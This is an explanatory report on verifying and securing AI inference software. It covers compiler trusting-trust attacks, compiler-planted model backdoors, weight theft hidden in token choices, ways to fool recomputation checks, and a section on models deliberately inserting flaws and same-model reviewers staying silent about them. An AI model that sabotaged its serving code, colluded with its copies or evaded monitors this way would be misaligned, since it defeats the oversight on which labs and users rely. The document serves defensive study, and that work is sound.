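For two decades, few people knew of a practical way to detect this attack. *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2005) described one that needs a second compiler from a different origin. To check a suspect compiler, A, an engineer first translates A's source code with an unrelated compiler, B. The resulting compiler should behave as A's source code specifies, though its bytes will differ from A's because B chooses different instructions. The engineer then uses this new compiler to translate A's source code again. The final output should match A bit for bit, but will differ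 if A contains something extra.

The test works only if the engineer has the exact source code from which A was built and the build produces the same bytes every time. Even a date stamp in the file can make the bytes differ. Compiler B must not contain a trap that recognises A's source code and inserts the same extra lines. B can have other faults, although a fault that affects this translation would probably cause a false alarm. The engineer also has to trust the computer and the program that compares the results.

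Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, proved that the method works under stated assumptions and tried it on several compilers, including the large and widely used GCC. A match proves only that the compiler corresponds to its source code, so the test will still pass if the source code itself contains a secret password.

In a discussion of *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, Evron (2009) objected that the chain of trust extends far beyond compilers. Wheeler answered that one can define "compiler" to include other components. An AI laboratory has its own loop, in which the inference engine runs the model and the model writes parts of the next engine. An attacker who controlled the engine could in principle alter the code that the model appears to write, and so compromise the next engine too.

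Unlike Thompson's attack, which left no trace in source code, an alteration in this loop would appear in the source code the model writes, where a reader could find it. A laboratory that tests AI-written kernels without reading them gives up this advantage.

Engineers can use Wheeler's method on the compilers and build tools that a model writes, but not on the model itself. Nobody has readable source code that describes everything a model should do, and training the model again would almost certainly produce different weights, so engineers would learn nothing from a mismatch.

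### Can a compiler change the model itself?

AI companies also use compilers to turn a model into instructions for a chip. Two research projects show that an attacker can use this step to plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

In *ImpNet*, first released in 2022, Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues assumed that the attacker controls the compiler. The compiler adds the backdoor while it translates the model, so the training data and the original weights contain no sign of it. Someone could examine both thoroughly and still approve a model that misbehaves when it runs. The lesson is close to Thompson's, with a model's weights in place of the source code, but this compiler does not have to reproduce itself.

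*Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) shows that compiling a model can activate a backdoor even if nobody has tampered with the compiler. Compilers slightly change the results of a model's calculations, much as different kernels do. An attacker who publishes a model can prepare it so that these small changes activate the backdoor. The model passes every test before compilation and misbehaves afterwards. The researchers also found popular public models that answered certain inputs differently after compilation, although nobody had prepared them to do so.

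Neither project attacked a commercial chat service. A laboratory that trains its own model also faces less risk from a model prepared for such an attack than a company that downloads one. But both projects give engineers a reason to run their safety tests on the compiled model that customers use, running on the same type of chip. The compiler fault that affected Claude in 2025 was an accident, but tests on the original weights could not have revealed it either.

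### Claude's C compiler

In February 2026, Anthropic announced a C compiler that Claude wrote, which makes the comparison with Thompson more concrete. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Chris Lattner (2026) examined its source code and history, both published by Anthropic. Lattner created LLVM, a set of compiler components that much of the industry uses, and runs Modular, whose products include an inference engine.

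Lattner compares the compiler to the early work of a strong team of students. It follows the designs of GCC and LLVM so closely that he believes Claude in effect translated large parts of them into Rust. He found nothing new in it. Several design choices seemed meant to pass the available tests, and he doubts that the compiler will work well on programs unlike those tests.

Claude may have copied some of the mistakes in GCC and LLVM, but it is very unlikely to have copied a trap like Thompson's, which exists only in the installed program and not in the source code that a model learns from. An AI-written compiler could therefore be useful as the second compiler in Wheeler's test. A suitable one has often been hard to find, because few people write a complete compiler for an old language. If models can write one cheaply, engineers could repeat the test with several.

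Claude's compiler is not ready for that job. If it handles only familiar programs correctly, it will probably produce false alarms when it translates a large compiler. It also depends on older tools, because building it requires an existing Rust compiler, and the standard one uses LLVM. A trap could in theory reach Claude's compiler through these tools, but it would have to recognise and alter a program that did not exist when the attacker designed it.

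There is also no public evidence that Anthropic uses the compiler to build the software that runs Claude. The compiler does show that a model can write one of the tools on which Thompson's attack depends. Anthropic published its source code, which makes it easier to check. Outsiders cannot inspect the kernels and compilers that a lab keeps private.

### Could a model sabotage the software?

A model might also add a flaw on purpose, for instance to avoid supervision or because an attacker had tampered with its training. Wheeler's method would not detect the flaw, because it would be in the source code. Ordinary tests might also miss it, because the model could make it take effect only under conditions that tests are unlikely to create. The text a model generates is also input to the engine that runs it, so a model can affect the engine even without permission to change the engine's code.

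Review by another copy of the model is weakest against sabotage. A copy will catch at least some honest mistakes, but if the writer left a flaw in on purpose, a copy with the same aims might recognise it and say nothing. In the earlier example, all 100 flawed changes could then get through. Khullar and colleagues point out that the leniency they measured has a similar effect without any such intent. A reviewer from another company may therefore be worth using against sabotage even if it finds fewer ordinary bugs.

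Anthropic has published risk reports on whether its models might sabotage the company's work. In those on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.6, it judged the risk of a catastrophe from such sabotage to be very low but not negligible. It argued that its tests had found no sign of consistent harmful goals, and that the models would struggle to carry out a complicated plan without getting caught. The second argument weakens as models improve, so the conclusion may not apply to newer ones. Anthropic also has an interest in the result because it is assessing its own products.

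There is no public evidence that a model has deliberately put a flaw in the software that serves it. Models have attacked other systems during security tests, including an internal package server, so some will take harmful steps to complete a task. But that is different from secretly weakening the software that serves them. The lack of known cases is also only modest evidence that it hasn't happened, because a deliberate flaw can look like a mistake. An engineer who finds a missing permission check would normally fix it without asking whether the author left it out on purpose.

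### Shared or custom software?

If a model can write a whole serving system for one task, as VibeServe's agents did, more operators may stop using a shared engine like vLLM. A flaw in a custom system exposes only the operator who runs it, rather than everyone who runs the affected version of vLLM.

If ten operators all use one engine, and there is a 5 percent chance that it contains a serious flaw, there is a 5 percent chance that all ten are exposed together. If each operator has its own engine with the same 5 percent chance of a flaw, and the flaws are unrelated, all ten will almost never be exposed at once, but the chance that at least one is exposed rises to about 40 percent. The expected number of exposed operators is 0.5 in both cases.

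But fewer people read a custom engine's code, and nobody outside the company reports its bugs. If this doubles the chance of a serious flaw to 10 percent, the expected number of exposed operators also doubles, to one. Separate engines prevent a single flaw from hitting every operator on the same day, but the typical operator faces more risk. When someone finds a flaw in vLLM, a public warning can reach every user, whereas an operator with a private engine may learn of a flaw only after an attack.

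The assumption that the flaws are unrelated may also be wrong. Ten engines written by the same model could contain the same mistake in ten different forms, as many of the programs in the circle experiment did. An attacker could ask that model to write a similar engine, then study it for likely flaws. Because the operators would no longer share code, a public warning about one engine would not identify the lines to repair in the other nine.

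Custom code makes most sense for kernels and other numerical work, where the gain in speed is large and a reference implementation can reveal mistakes. It makes less sense for logins, media decoding and messages between machines. These parts seldom limit a model's speed, and attackers can reach several of them directly, so it matters most here that many people have read the code.

### Filters and logs on the same servers

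AI companies often use a second, smaller model to check prompts and answers for dangerous content. They also keep logs so that engineers can investigate problems. These protections are less independent than they seem if they depend on the same serving software as the main model.

Suppose a faulty kernel corrupts the calculations for long texts. The main model may then give a harmful answer to a long prompt that it would normally refuse. If the filter runs on the same kernel, the fault also affects its check of that long text, and it may approve the answer.

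Suppose a fault in the serving software affects one request in 1,000, and a tenth of the affected answers are harmful. That makes one harmful answer per 10,000 requests. A filter that works normally and misses 1 percent of harmful answers would let through one per million requests. If the fault also disables the filter, all the harmful answers get through, a hundred times as many. Testing the filter on a server without the fault would not reveal this.

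Logs can fail in a similar way. If the engine mixes up two customers' requests before it writes the log, the log will record the mixed-up version as if it were correct. An attacker who controls the engine may be able to change or delete the entries that would reveal the attack. AI agents that read the logs to look for problems may also run on the affected servers.

Anthropic's measurements of Claude's work have a related weakness. According to Anthropic, Claude succeeded at 76 percent of the most open-ended programming tasks in May 2026, but another Claude model judged which sessions succeeded. If both models miss the same kind of mistake, the score will be too high.

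Information from outside the stack does not have this problem. Users' complaints led Anthropic to discover the faults of 2025, because people could judge the answers without relying on its inference software to check them.

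## How can anyone check what an inference server actually ran?

A customer can't tell from the text an inference server returns which weights, engine or settings produced it. A company that promises a full-precision model could quantize it to save money, and an attacker could change the system prompt. Even the operator may not know exactly what its servers are doing, as Anthropic found in 2025.

Engineers can check the files, the machine, the calculation or the finished answers.

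| Question | Method | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Are these the files the publisher released? | Hashes, signatures and build records | Anyone who installs the files |
| Did the machine load an approved program? | Attestation by the hardware | Operators, auditors, and customers if the service offers it |
| Do the answers match a second calculation? | Recomputing a sample | Anyone who has the weights |
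| Do the answers resemble the right model's? | Statistical tests | Any customer |

### Checking the files

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, such as a model's weights. Changing even one bit of the file changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same SHA-256 hash, a common type. An operator who knows the correct hash can therefore detect swapped or damaged weights. But an attacker who controls the page that lists the hash can replace both the file and the hash.

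Digital signatures let an operator check that a downloaded file is the one the publisher signed. The publisher keeps a private key secret and gives everyone the matching public key. To sign a file, the publisher computes its hash and uses the private key to turn the hash into a signature. The operator hashes the downloaded file and uses the public key to check that the signature belongs to that hash. The check fails if the file has changed or if someone signed it with a different key.

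A model is usually a folder of files, so to sign one, the publisher lists the hash of every file and signs the list. The list can include the configuration and the chat template, in which case verification would fail if an attacker added malicious code to the template.

A valid signature shows only that someone with the key approved the release. In March 2026, attackers used a stolen token to publish harmful versions of LiteLLM, so PyPI treated these as authorised releases. Downloads of those versions would have matched the hashes on PyPI. In October, LiteLLM's own pipeline signed the attackers' code.

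A provenance record describes how a file was made, including which source code and build service produced it. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a public standard that grades how far such a record can be trusted. At level 1, the project only has to supply a record. At level 2, a hosted build service creates and signs it. At level 3, the service also isolates each build from other builds and prevents the build's own steps from accessing the signing key.

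An operator can then accept only packages that a particular service built from a particular repository. This rule would have blocked the March versions of LiteLLM, because the attackers uploaded them directly. It might not have blocked the October version, which came from the real pipeline. A build record can include the repository that started the build but omit code that a later step fetched from elsewhere.

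Reproducible builds let anyone check whether a release was built from its published source code. If the same source always produces the same bytes, they can rebuild the release and compare the hashes. If LiteLLM's builds had been reproducible, anyone who rebuilt the October release from its real repository would have got files that differed from the published ones. Rebuilding does not reveal harmful code in the source. It can also miss a compromised compiler if everyone uses the same one, which is why Wheeler's test needs a second compiler.

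These methods work better for ordinary software than for models. Nobody can rebuild a model's weights exactly by training it again. Engines also compile some code as they start, so the instructions that run on the GPU may not be in any file the operator checked. Customers who use a model over the internet can't apply these methods because they never receive the files.

### Checking the machine

Attestation gives a distant customer or auditor evidence about which software a machine has loaded. Details differ between chips, but the process usually has four steps:

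1. As the protected environment starts, the hardware computes hashes of the software it loads. Together these hashes are called the measurement.
2. The verifier sends a random number. The processor signs this number and the measurement with a key that its manufacturer vouches for. The random number stops an attacker from sending an old report again.
3. The verifier checks the signature and compares the measurement with a list of approved programs.
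4. If everything matches, a key server releases the key to the encrypted weights, in a form that only the protected environment can read.

A machine with an altered engine would have a different measurement, so it would never get the key. A customer's software can also check the measurement before it sends a prompt.

Most of a language model's work happens on the GPU, which therefore needs protection of its own. According to a timeline by the blog Unmitigated Risk, Nvidia's H100 with this protection arrived in 2023, and in May 2025 Google announced cloud machines that use it. Software in the protected part of the CPU checks the GPU's report and encrypts the data that passes between the two chips. The final claim about what the server ran therefore depends on the attestation keys of both chips.

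Apple uses attestation in Private Cloud Compute, a service it announced in 2024 for requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. Apple publishes the measurement of each software release in a public log, and the customer's device sends its request only to servers whose measurement is in the log. Outside researchers can download and examine the software. In January 2026, Apple said its next models would build on Google's Gemini and its AI features would continue to run on its devices and Private Cloud Compute.

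In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published *TEE.fail*, an attack on this kind of hardware. According to SecurityWeek, the attacker needs physical access to the server and places a device between the processor and its memory to record the traffic. Earlier researchers had estimated that such equipment cost about $170,000. The new device cost under $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025), and was the first to work on servers with DDR5, the current type of memory.

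The recorded traffic is encrypted, but SC Media reports that Intel and AMD chips encrypt it deterministically, so the same value at the same memory address always looks the same after encryption. An attacker can watch for repeats and gradually work out what the processor is doing. The researchers extracted secret keys this way, including attestation keys from fully updated machines.

An attacker with a stolen attestation key can sign false reports. The researchers passed Nvidia's check while running an AI program with no protection. In the process described above, a key server that accepted such a report would give an unprotected machine the key to the weights.

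Intel and AMD did not plan to release fixes, according to SC Media. Most criminals lack the physical access that the attack requires, but a cloud company's staff have it, and attestation is supposed to protect customers from them too. An attacker could also take the key from a server they own and use it to impersonate a protected server elsewhere. A verifier can reduce that risk by accepting only chips that a cloud company confirms are in its buildings, but the customer then has to trust the cloud company again.

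Even with secure hardware, attestation identifies the program but does not show that it is correct. A server running the version of vLLM with the video flaw would still produce a valid report. If an attacker used the flaw to take over the running server, the measurement would usually stay the same. The measurement of a private engine also means little to a customer unless an auditor has examined the code, and the auditor would have to repeat the work after each update.

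### Recomputing the answers

Someone who has the weights can repeat the calculation and compare the results. In principle, a server could instead attach a mathematical proof that it ran the right model, which a customer could check without the weights. Such proofs are far too slow at present. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) estimates that one such system would take about 23 days to generate a proof for a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion weights, and another 18 days to check it.

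Ordinary recomputation is fast, but it has to deal with randomness and rounding. The randomness disappears if the server and the verifier use the same seed, a number that determines everything a random number generator produces. The server can then choose each token as follows:

token = argmax(logit / temperature + noise)

A server can choose a token by adding random noise to each token's logit, which is the model's raw score for that token, and taking the argmax, the token with the highest total. If the noise is −ln(−ln u), where u is a random number between 0 and 1 drawn separately for each token, each token is chosen with exactly the probability the model gives it. vLLM uses an equivalent method.

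Suppose the prompt is "The capital of Australia is", the temperature is 1 and the model considers three tokens. The seed gives all three columns the same noise, and each cell shows the logit followed by the total.

| Token | Noise | Server with the right model | Verifier, slightly different rounding | Server with a swapped model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.2 | 3.00 → **3.20** | 2.98 → **3.18** | 2.40 → 2.60 |
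| Sydney | 0.9 | 2.00 → 2.90 | 2.03 → 2.93 | 2.30 → **3.20** |
| Melbourne | 1.1 | 0.50 → 1.60 | 0.51 → 1.61 | 0.60 → 1.70 |

The rounding differences change the totals slightly, but the verifier still gets Canberra. The swapped model outputs Sydney, when the right model should have output Canberra with this seed. If the verifier didn't know the seed, Sydney would be weak evidence of a swap, because the right model outputs it about 25 percent of the time.

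*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a test called Token-DiFR. For each token, the verifier takes the highest total and subtracts the total of the token the server sent. If the server sent Sydney, the result is 3.18 − 2.93 = 0.25. A match gives zero, and a near-tie that rounding could have decided either way gives a very small number. The verifier then averages the results over many tokens.

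The verifier passes the prompt and the server's whole answer through the model at once, which gives the scores for every position. This is three to five times as fast as generating the answer again. If one token differs, the rest of the comparison is still valid, because the verifier scores each position using the server's preceding text.

When both sides run the same model correctly, over 98 percent of tokens match. But a slightly altered model often produces more than 95 percent of the same tokens, so the verifier needs a lot of text to tell them apart. Karvonen and colleagues tested several faults on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with 30 billion weights. The table gives detection scores when the verifier allows false alarms on at most 1 percent of honest batches. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

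| Fault | 100 tokens | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Weights stored in 4 bits instead of 16 | 0.792 | 0.977 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| KV cache stored in 8 bits | 0.537 | 0.587 | 0.718 | 1.000 |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.499 | 0.498 | 0.498 | 0.498 |

The paper's main result is a score above 0.999 for 4-bit weights within 300 tokens, but this score averages over all false-alarm rates. An operator who wants few false alarms would need closer to 1,000 tokens. At $3 per million tokens, recomputing even 10,000 tokens would cost only about three cents.

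The test missed the temperature change because the honest servers in the comparison used different GPUs and settings, which made small differences look normal. When the verifier used the same hardware and software as the server, the test caught the change within a few thousand tokens. Simpler statistics that ignore the seed also caught it, but a dishonest provider can fool those. When Karvonen and colleagues adjusted the temperature of a quantized model until its average probabilities looked right, the simpler test did little better than guessing, but Token-DiFR still detected the quantization.

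Someone also has to decide which differences are acceptable. Hugging Face's software ran the same 30-billion-weight model without any deliberate fault, yet its average gap from the vLLM reference was 0.06, larger than the 4-bit version's 0.05, though the 4-bit version more often chose tokens that the reference had ruled out entirely. Karvonen and colleagues left Hugging Face out of their set of honest servers for this model. A provider that used it would have failed the test, and could reasonably have objected to vLLM being the standard.

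### Fingerprints of the calculation

TOPLOC, a method from Ong and colleagues, checks activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes to produce each token. It doesn't need a shared seed. Every 32 tokens, the server records the 128 largest activations in the last layer, because rounding affects large numbers least. It packs them into a 258-byte fingerprint, about a thousandth the size of all the activations for those tokens.

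The verifier recomputes the activations and compares them with the fingerprint. TOPLOC allows up to 38 of the 128 activations to differ in order of magnitude, and also limits differences in their digits. In honest runs on different GPUs and software, at most 28 differed in order of magnitude. At least 125 differed with the wrong model, and at least 67 differed when researchers secretly told the model to praise tacos in every response.

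TOPLOC produced no errors in these tests. The lack of false alarms is less impressive because Ong and colleagues chose the limits after looking at some of the same honest runs, but the gap between 28 and 67 leaves a good margin. The method is less reliable at detecting small changes. It can barely distinguish 8-bit from 16-bit calculations, and Ong and colleagues expect it to miss minor changes to a prompt or slight retraining. Creating a fingerprint takes about a quarter of a millisecond per token.

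Activation-DiFR, a method by Karvonen and colleagues that is similar to TOPLOC, combines the activations into a few numbers instead of selecting the largest ones. It detected 4-bit weights from as few as two tokens, and it sends 25 to 75 percent less data than TOPLOC for the same accuracy.

A dishonest provider can get around both methods by generating the answer with a small model, then passing the finished text through the large model once to create genuine fingerprints. These would show that the large model had processed the text, but not that it had generated it. The provider would still save money, because processing a text costs much less than generating it, though it would save less than by skipping the large model altogether. Token-DiFR would catch this because it checks the choice of each token.

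*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a reasoning model trained partly on computers whose owners the organisers had no reason to trust. Verifiers used TOPLOC to check random batches of the text these computers generated, up to 100 times faster than the computers had produced it. The system rewarded owners for valid batches and penalised them for invalid ones. Owners didn't know which batches would be checked, so cheating on any of them was risky.

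### Who can recompute?

Anyone can recompute answers from a model whose weights are public. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues checked five companies that hosted Llama 3.1 8B, one of Meta's public models. They sent each company 2,000 prompts at temperature zero, where sampling noise has no effect and so no seed is needed. They then compared about 500,000 tokens per company with the output of their own copy of the model.

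Groq's results were close to those of the full-precision model, and Silicon Flow's matched the 8-bit version it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more. Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older chat template, which probably explains much of their difference, so the results do not show that their service was worse. A dishonest company could pass this test by running the proper model only for requests at temperature zero.

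Customers don't have the weights of closed models like Claude and GPT, so only the laboratory, or an auditor it lets in, can recompute the answers. The auditor would also need the seeds and the exact sampling code. Speculative decoding complicates the check, because the server would have to record whether it accepted, rejected or added each token. Karvonen and colleagues propose a way to do this but have not tested it.

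### Catching weights hidden in answers

Recomputation can also help protect the weights. Suppose an attacker controls an inference server that can send data out only through its answers. The attacker could still steal the model slowly by hiding its weights in the choice of words, a technique called steganography. When two tokens are equally acceptable, choosing one could mean 0 and the other 1. An accomplice posing as an ordinary customer would collect and decode the answers.

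A shared seed removes most of an attacker's freedom to choose tokens. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes recording every prompt, answer and seed, and recomputing a random sample on a separate, isolated server. In the paper's experiments, rounding left more than one plausible token at only about 2 percent of positions. An attacker who departs from the expected tokens more often than that risks detection.

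Rinberg and colleagues calculate that, for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the check would reduce an attacker's capacity to hide data to less than 0.5 percent of the original, slowing theft more than 200-fold. If a service sends out a terabyte of text per day, stealing a one-terabyte model would take over 200 days instead of about one. By then, the laboratory might have replaced the model or discovered the break-in some other way.

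The sample can be small. If each message is about two kilobytes, a terabyte is 500 million messages. If 1 percent of these carry hidden data, a random sample of slightly more than 100,000 messages, or about 0.02 percent of the traffic, would very probably include at least 1,000 that do.

False alarms are harder to judge because the paper gives two different rates. The abstract gives a rate below 10⁻², or 1 percent, but the list of results gives 10⁻² percent, a hundred times lower. A billion honest tokens would produce up to 10 million false alarms at the first rate and 100,000 at the second. Security staff couldn't investigate even 100,000 one by one, so they would have to look for patterns across customers or machines. Rinberg and colleagues leave open how to group the tokens, since an attacker could spread the data over many accounts. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*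 (2026) applies statistics that keep the false-alarm rate under control even if the operator checks the evidence continually.

The 200-fold figure also assumes that the attacker cannot tamper with the records, predict which messages the verifier will check, or take over the verifier, and that the weights have no other way out. An attacker who used the SGLang flaw that broadcasts weights to another machine would not need to hide them in answers. Rinberg and colleagues measured ordinary conversations, but an attacker could search for prompts that leave more tokens to choose from.

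The same check would reveal many accidental faults. In one experiment, Karvonen and colleagues made a server ignore the model's scores for 1 percent of tokens and pick at random from the two most likely candidates. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, their usual average did not detect this, but a version that counted only the largest gaps detected it perfectly with 10,000 tokens. A laboratory could therefore run the check to detect faults like those in Claude in 2025, even if it isn't worried about theft.

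### Testing from the outside

A customer with neither the weights nor the seeds can still compare a service's answers with those of a trusted copy of the model. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a statistical test for this. The customer sends the same prompts to both, several times each, and counts how often two answers have the same token or character in the same position. If the service's answers resemble each other more than they resemble the trusted copy's, the service is probably running a different model.

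In simulations, the researchers used 250 answers from each source, an average of 10 for each of 25 prompts. With a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, the test caught altered models with a median probability of 77.4 percent, so a dishonest provider would often pass a single test. The alterations included quantization and watermarks, which are hidden patterns that mark text as AI-written. The test almost always caught the substitution of an entirely different model.

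Gao and colleagues then tested 31 services from nine companies that hosted Llama models in summer 2024. They lowered the false-alarm rate to 1 percent and repeated each test ten times. Eleven of the 31 services failed, meaning their outputs differed from those of the weights Meta had published. That is far more than chance would explain. All of Perplexity's services failed, and its version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Each test cost at most a dollar. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the companies whose services all passed, but the researchers say they shared nothing with any of the companies before publication.

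A different answer is not necessarily worse. On a programming test, the size of the difference between answers accounted for only about 39 percent of the variation in how much accuracy differed.

For a closed model, the trusted copy can also be the official service. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examines "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to resell access to well-known models. One reseller's GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini gave answers that differed statistically from OpenAI's on two sets of difficult questions. According to the paper, passing the test does not certify a service as faithful, because the result applies only to the prompts tested. A customer can also check whether a service has changed by comparing its answers with earlier ones, but this does not show whether the service was faithful at the start.

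### Moonshot's checks of other hosts

Publishers of open models have a reason to test other companies' servers, because users may blame the model for a host's mistakes. The Chinese company Moonshot AI publishes the Kimi models and also hosts them. Its *K2 Vendor Verifier* tests whether other hosts make the same decisions about calling tools, such as a web search, as Moonshot's own service does.

EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, a version of the test for general use, sends 2,000 prompts, half of the full set. The main score combines missed and unnecessary tool calls. If Moonshot's service and a host each call a tool for 1,000 prompts, but both do so for only 700 of the same prompts, the host scores 70 percent. The test also checks whether each call has the correct format.

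Karvonen and colleagues report that some hosts of the first Kimi K2 models scored 61 to 72 percent. These scores are less alarming than they sound, because a perfect score is unrealistic when the server chooses tokens at random. In results from 15 November 2025 for a newer model, Kimi K2 Thinking, Moonshot listed a similarity of "at least 73 percent" for its own Turbo service. Tool-call format is easier to judge, and every call from Moonshot's services and the host Fireworks was valid.

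Some failures came from the model's own files. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an attempt to match Moonshot's scores with vLLM, and advises users to download versions of Kimi K2 with updated chat templates. A host that had installed the earlier files correctly could therefore still have scored badly.

Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes a broader set of tests that the company released with its Kimi K2.6 model. The tests include reading text in images and solving problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, on which Moonshot's own service scores 98.4 percent. The AIME test requires 32 answers to each of 30 problems, 960 in total, and each answer can be up to 98,304 tokens long. These long answers may expose faults that Gao and colleagues' 50-token answers would miss, but they cost much more to generate.

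Any customer can run these tests, but they measure typical behaviour on a limited set of prompts. Moonshot's prompts are public, so a dishonest host could recognise them and treat them differently. A model with a backdoor would also pass, because the tester wouldn't know the trigger. Rare faults are hard to find even when nobody is cheating. When Anthropic's routing fault began in August 2025, a test of 250 requests to Sonnet 4 would have included only about two that were misrouted.

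## What limits the damage when part of the stack fails?

Ordinary precautions would have prevented or shortened most of the known failures in serving software. Each precaution has a drawback, which is usually why people left it out.

| Measure | Failure it would have stopped or shortened | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Private network, and a login by default | Strangers copying weights through SGLang's own functions | More setup, and keys to manage |
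| Weights in safetensors instead of pickle | SGLang running code hidden in a weight file | Converting old files |
| Sandboxed chat templates | SGLang's reranking flaw | A few unusual templates stop working |
| Pinned dependencies and a short wait before updating | Both harmful LiteLLM releases | Security fixes may arrive late |
| Credentials that expire | Both LiteLLM break-ins | Rebuilding the release process |
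| Staged rollouts with quality monitoring | The 2025 faults in Claude | Slower releases, and two versions to run |
| Different people to write, approve and deploy code | Harmful releases from one stolen account | Waiting for a colleague |
| A cap on outbound data | Rapid copying of a whole model | Harder research and training across sites |

### Safer defaults

If SGLang had refused outside connections until the operator set an API key, strangers could not have used its functions to copy the weights. CERT/CC advised operators to keep SGLang off untrusted networks, disable functions they did not use, and turn off pickle for internal messages. These steps cost little money, but newcomers want a model running within minutes, and every required step puts some of them off. An engine can suit both operators and newcomers by requiring a key for all connections except those from the same machine.

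Safetensors is a file format that holds only the weights and a short description of their names and shapes, so loading it runs no code. It protects an operator only if the engine also rejects pickle files, which SGLang still accepted. Converting an old pickle file means opening it first, which is also risky, so engineers should do this on an isolated machine.

Chat templates lose little by running in a sandbox, because they rarely need more than text, conditions and loops. But sandboxes have flaws too. Anthropic (2026) lists flaws that its Claude models have found in open-source software, including a way out of the sandbox in Twig, a template language for websites. The list also includes flaws in runc, which starts containers, and Firecracker, which runs small virtual machines. The runc flaw let a harmful container image write to the host machine's files.

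Isolation is still worthwhile because an attacker then needs two flaws instead of one. Suppose an attacker has a 5 percent chance of breaking into a video decoder and a 5 percent chance of escaping from its container. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 0.25 percent. Isolation does add some delay each time the decoder passes its frames to the engine.

### Update at once, or wait?

Waiting one day before installing anything new would have avoided both harmful LiteLLM releases. But that delay would have been dangerous for LMDeploy users, because an attacker tried to exploit the software's image-link flaw on a decoy server within 13 hours of GitHub listing it.

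Operators can delay installing new releases by default and let an engineer approve urgent security fixes individually. The engineer has to check that each fix is genuine, since an attacker who controls a project's account can label a harmful release as urgent. Pinning also creates regular work, because the server keeps its old flaws until someone updates the pinned versions.

Harmful versions can be discovered even if every customer waits to install them, because security companies can scan new releases. They caught the October release this way, although the March attack was discovered after somebody installed it and their laptop crashed.

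### Expiring credentials and second approvals

If LiteLLM's build pipeline had used a publishing token valid for only a few minutes and requested it only in a separate release step, the compromised security scanner would have had no publishing token to steal in March. A 90-day limit on the key that LiteLLM exposed in May would have disabled it by 25 August, more than six weeks before an attacker used it in October.

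Expiry dates cause their own failures when nobody renews a key and a service stops. Automatic renewal avoids this, but it gives attackers another system to target.

Requiring a second person to approve each release would stop an attacker who has only one account, but it did not stop the October attacker, who had stolen several engineers' tokens. An approval that requires touching a physical security key is much harder to fake remotely.

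A compulsory delay on code changes also helps. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the US research organisation RAND suggests that companies facing state-sponsored attackers wait at least 24 hours between proposing and accepting a change to the code that controls access to the weights. An attacker who took over several engineers' accounts overnight could then not get a change accepted before the other engineers returned to work.

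Separating the duties of writing, reviewing and deploying code causes delay, which grows as AI models write more code for each reviewer to read. A second approval adds little protection if the approver hasn't read the change. If a laboratory lets one model write, review and deploy its serving software, it hasn't really separated these duties, even if its written policy says it has.

### Staged rollouts

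In a staged rollout, the operator first installs a new version on a small share of the servers and compares its answers with those of the old version. If Anthropic had first installed its faulty August 2025 update to Claude Opus 4.1 on 1 percent of its servers, the other 99 percent would have been unaffected, even if engineers had taken as long to notice.

They might have taken longer, because fewer affected users means fewer complaints. Large enough automatic tests can make up for this. In the earlier example of misrouted requests, the test score fell only 0.64 points from 80 percent. Engineers need about 61,000 answers from each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting such a small drop, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm.

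If each answer is 1,000 tokens long and a million tokens cost $3, the two sets would cost about $370. That is cheap for a large company, though long reasoning answers could cost a hundred times as much. The greater burden is running two versions at once and holding back improvements during the test.

Operators also need to roll out changes to settings in stages, including changes that engineers might not think of as new releases. In 2025, a load balancer adjustment worsened Claude's routing fault.

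### Limits on outbound data

The largest models take up a terabyte or more, which makes them slow to copy. An outbound cap takes advantage of this by limiting how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. A terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so the time to copy it is:

8,000,000,000,000 bits ÷ 1,000,000,000 bits per second = 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours

8,000,000,000,000 bits ÷ 1,000,000 bits per second = 8,000,000 seconds, or about 93 days

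Cutting the connection from 1 gigabit to 1 megabit per second therefore gives the company three months to notice the theft. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, describe the benefit with a simple model. If the company has a fixed chance p of detecting the thief each day, a theft that takes T days succeeds with probability

(1 − p)ᵀ

With a 1 percent chance of detection per day, a 93-day theft would succeed about 39 percent of the time.

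Compression weakens this protection. A thief can accept a damaged copy of the model and repair it later with some extra training, so the copy can be much smaller than the one an engine would need to run the model. Brown and colleagues compressed a small model to about a sixteenth of its size with little loss on a general knowledge test. At that ratio, the 93 days shrink to less than six, and the chance of success rises to about 94 percent.

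The ratio would be lower for a file that already stores its weights in 8 bits instead of 16. Brown and colleagues suggest that larger models may shrink by a factor of 100 or more. They based that estimate on how closely the compressed numbers match the originals, and did not test whether the largest models still worked. RAND advises companies to plan as if their weights were at least ten times smaller than the actual file.

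Ordinary traffic is a bigger problem for commercial services. A service that sends its customers a terabyte of text a day uses 93 megabits per second on average, so its cap on outgoing traffic has to be higher than that. If the cap is twice the average to allow for busy hours, another terabyte a day could be sent out without slowing anyone down.

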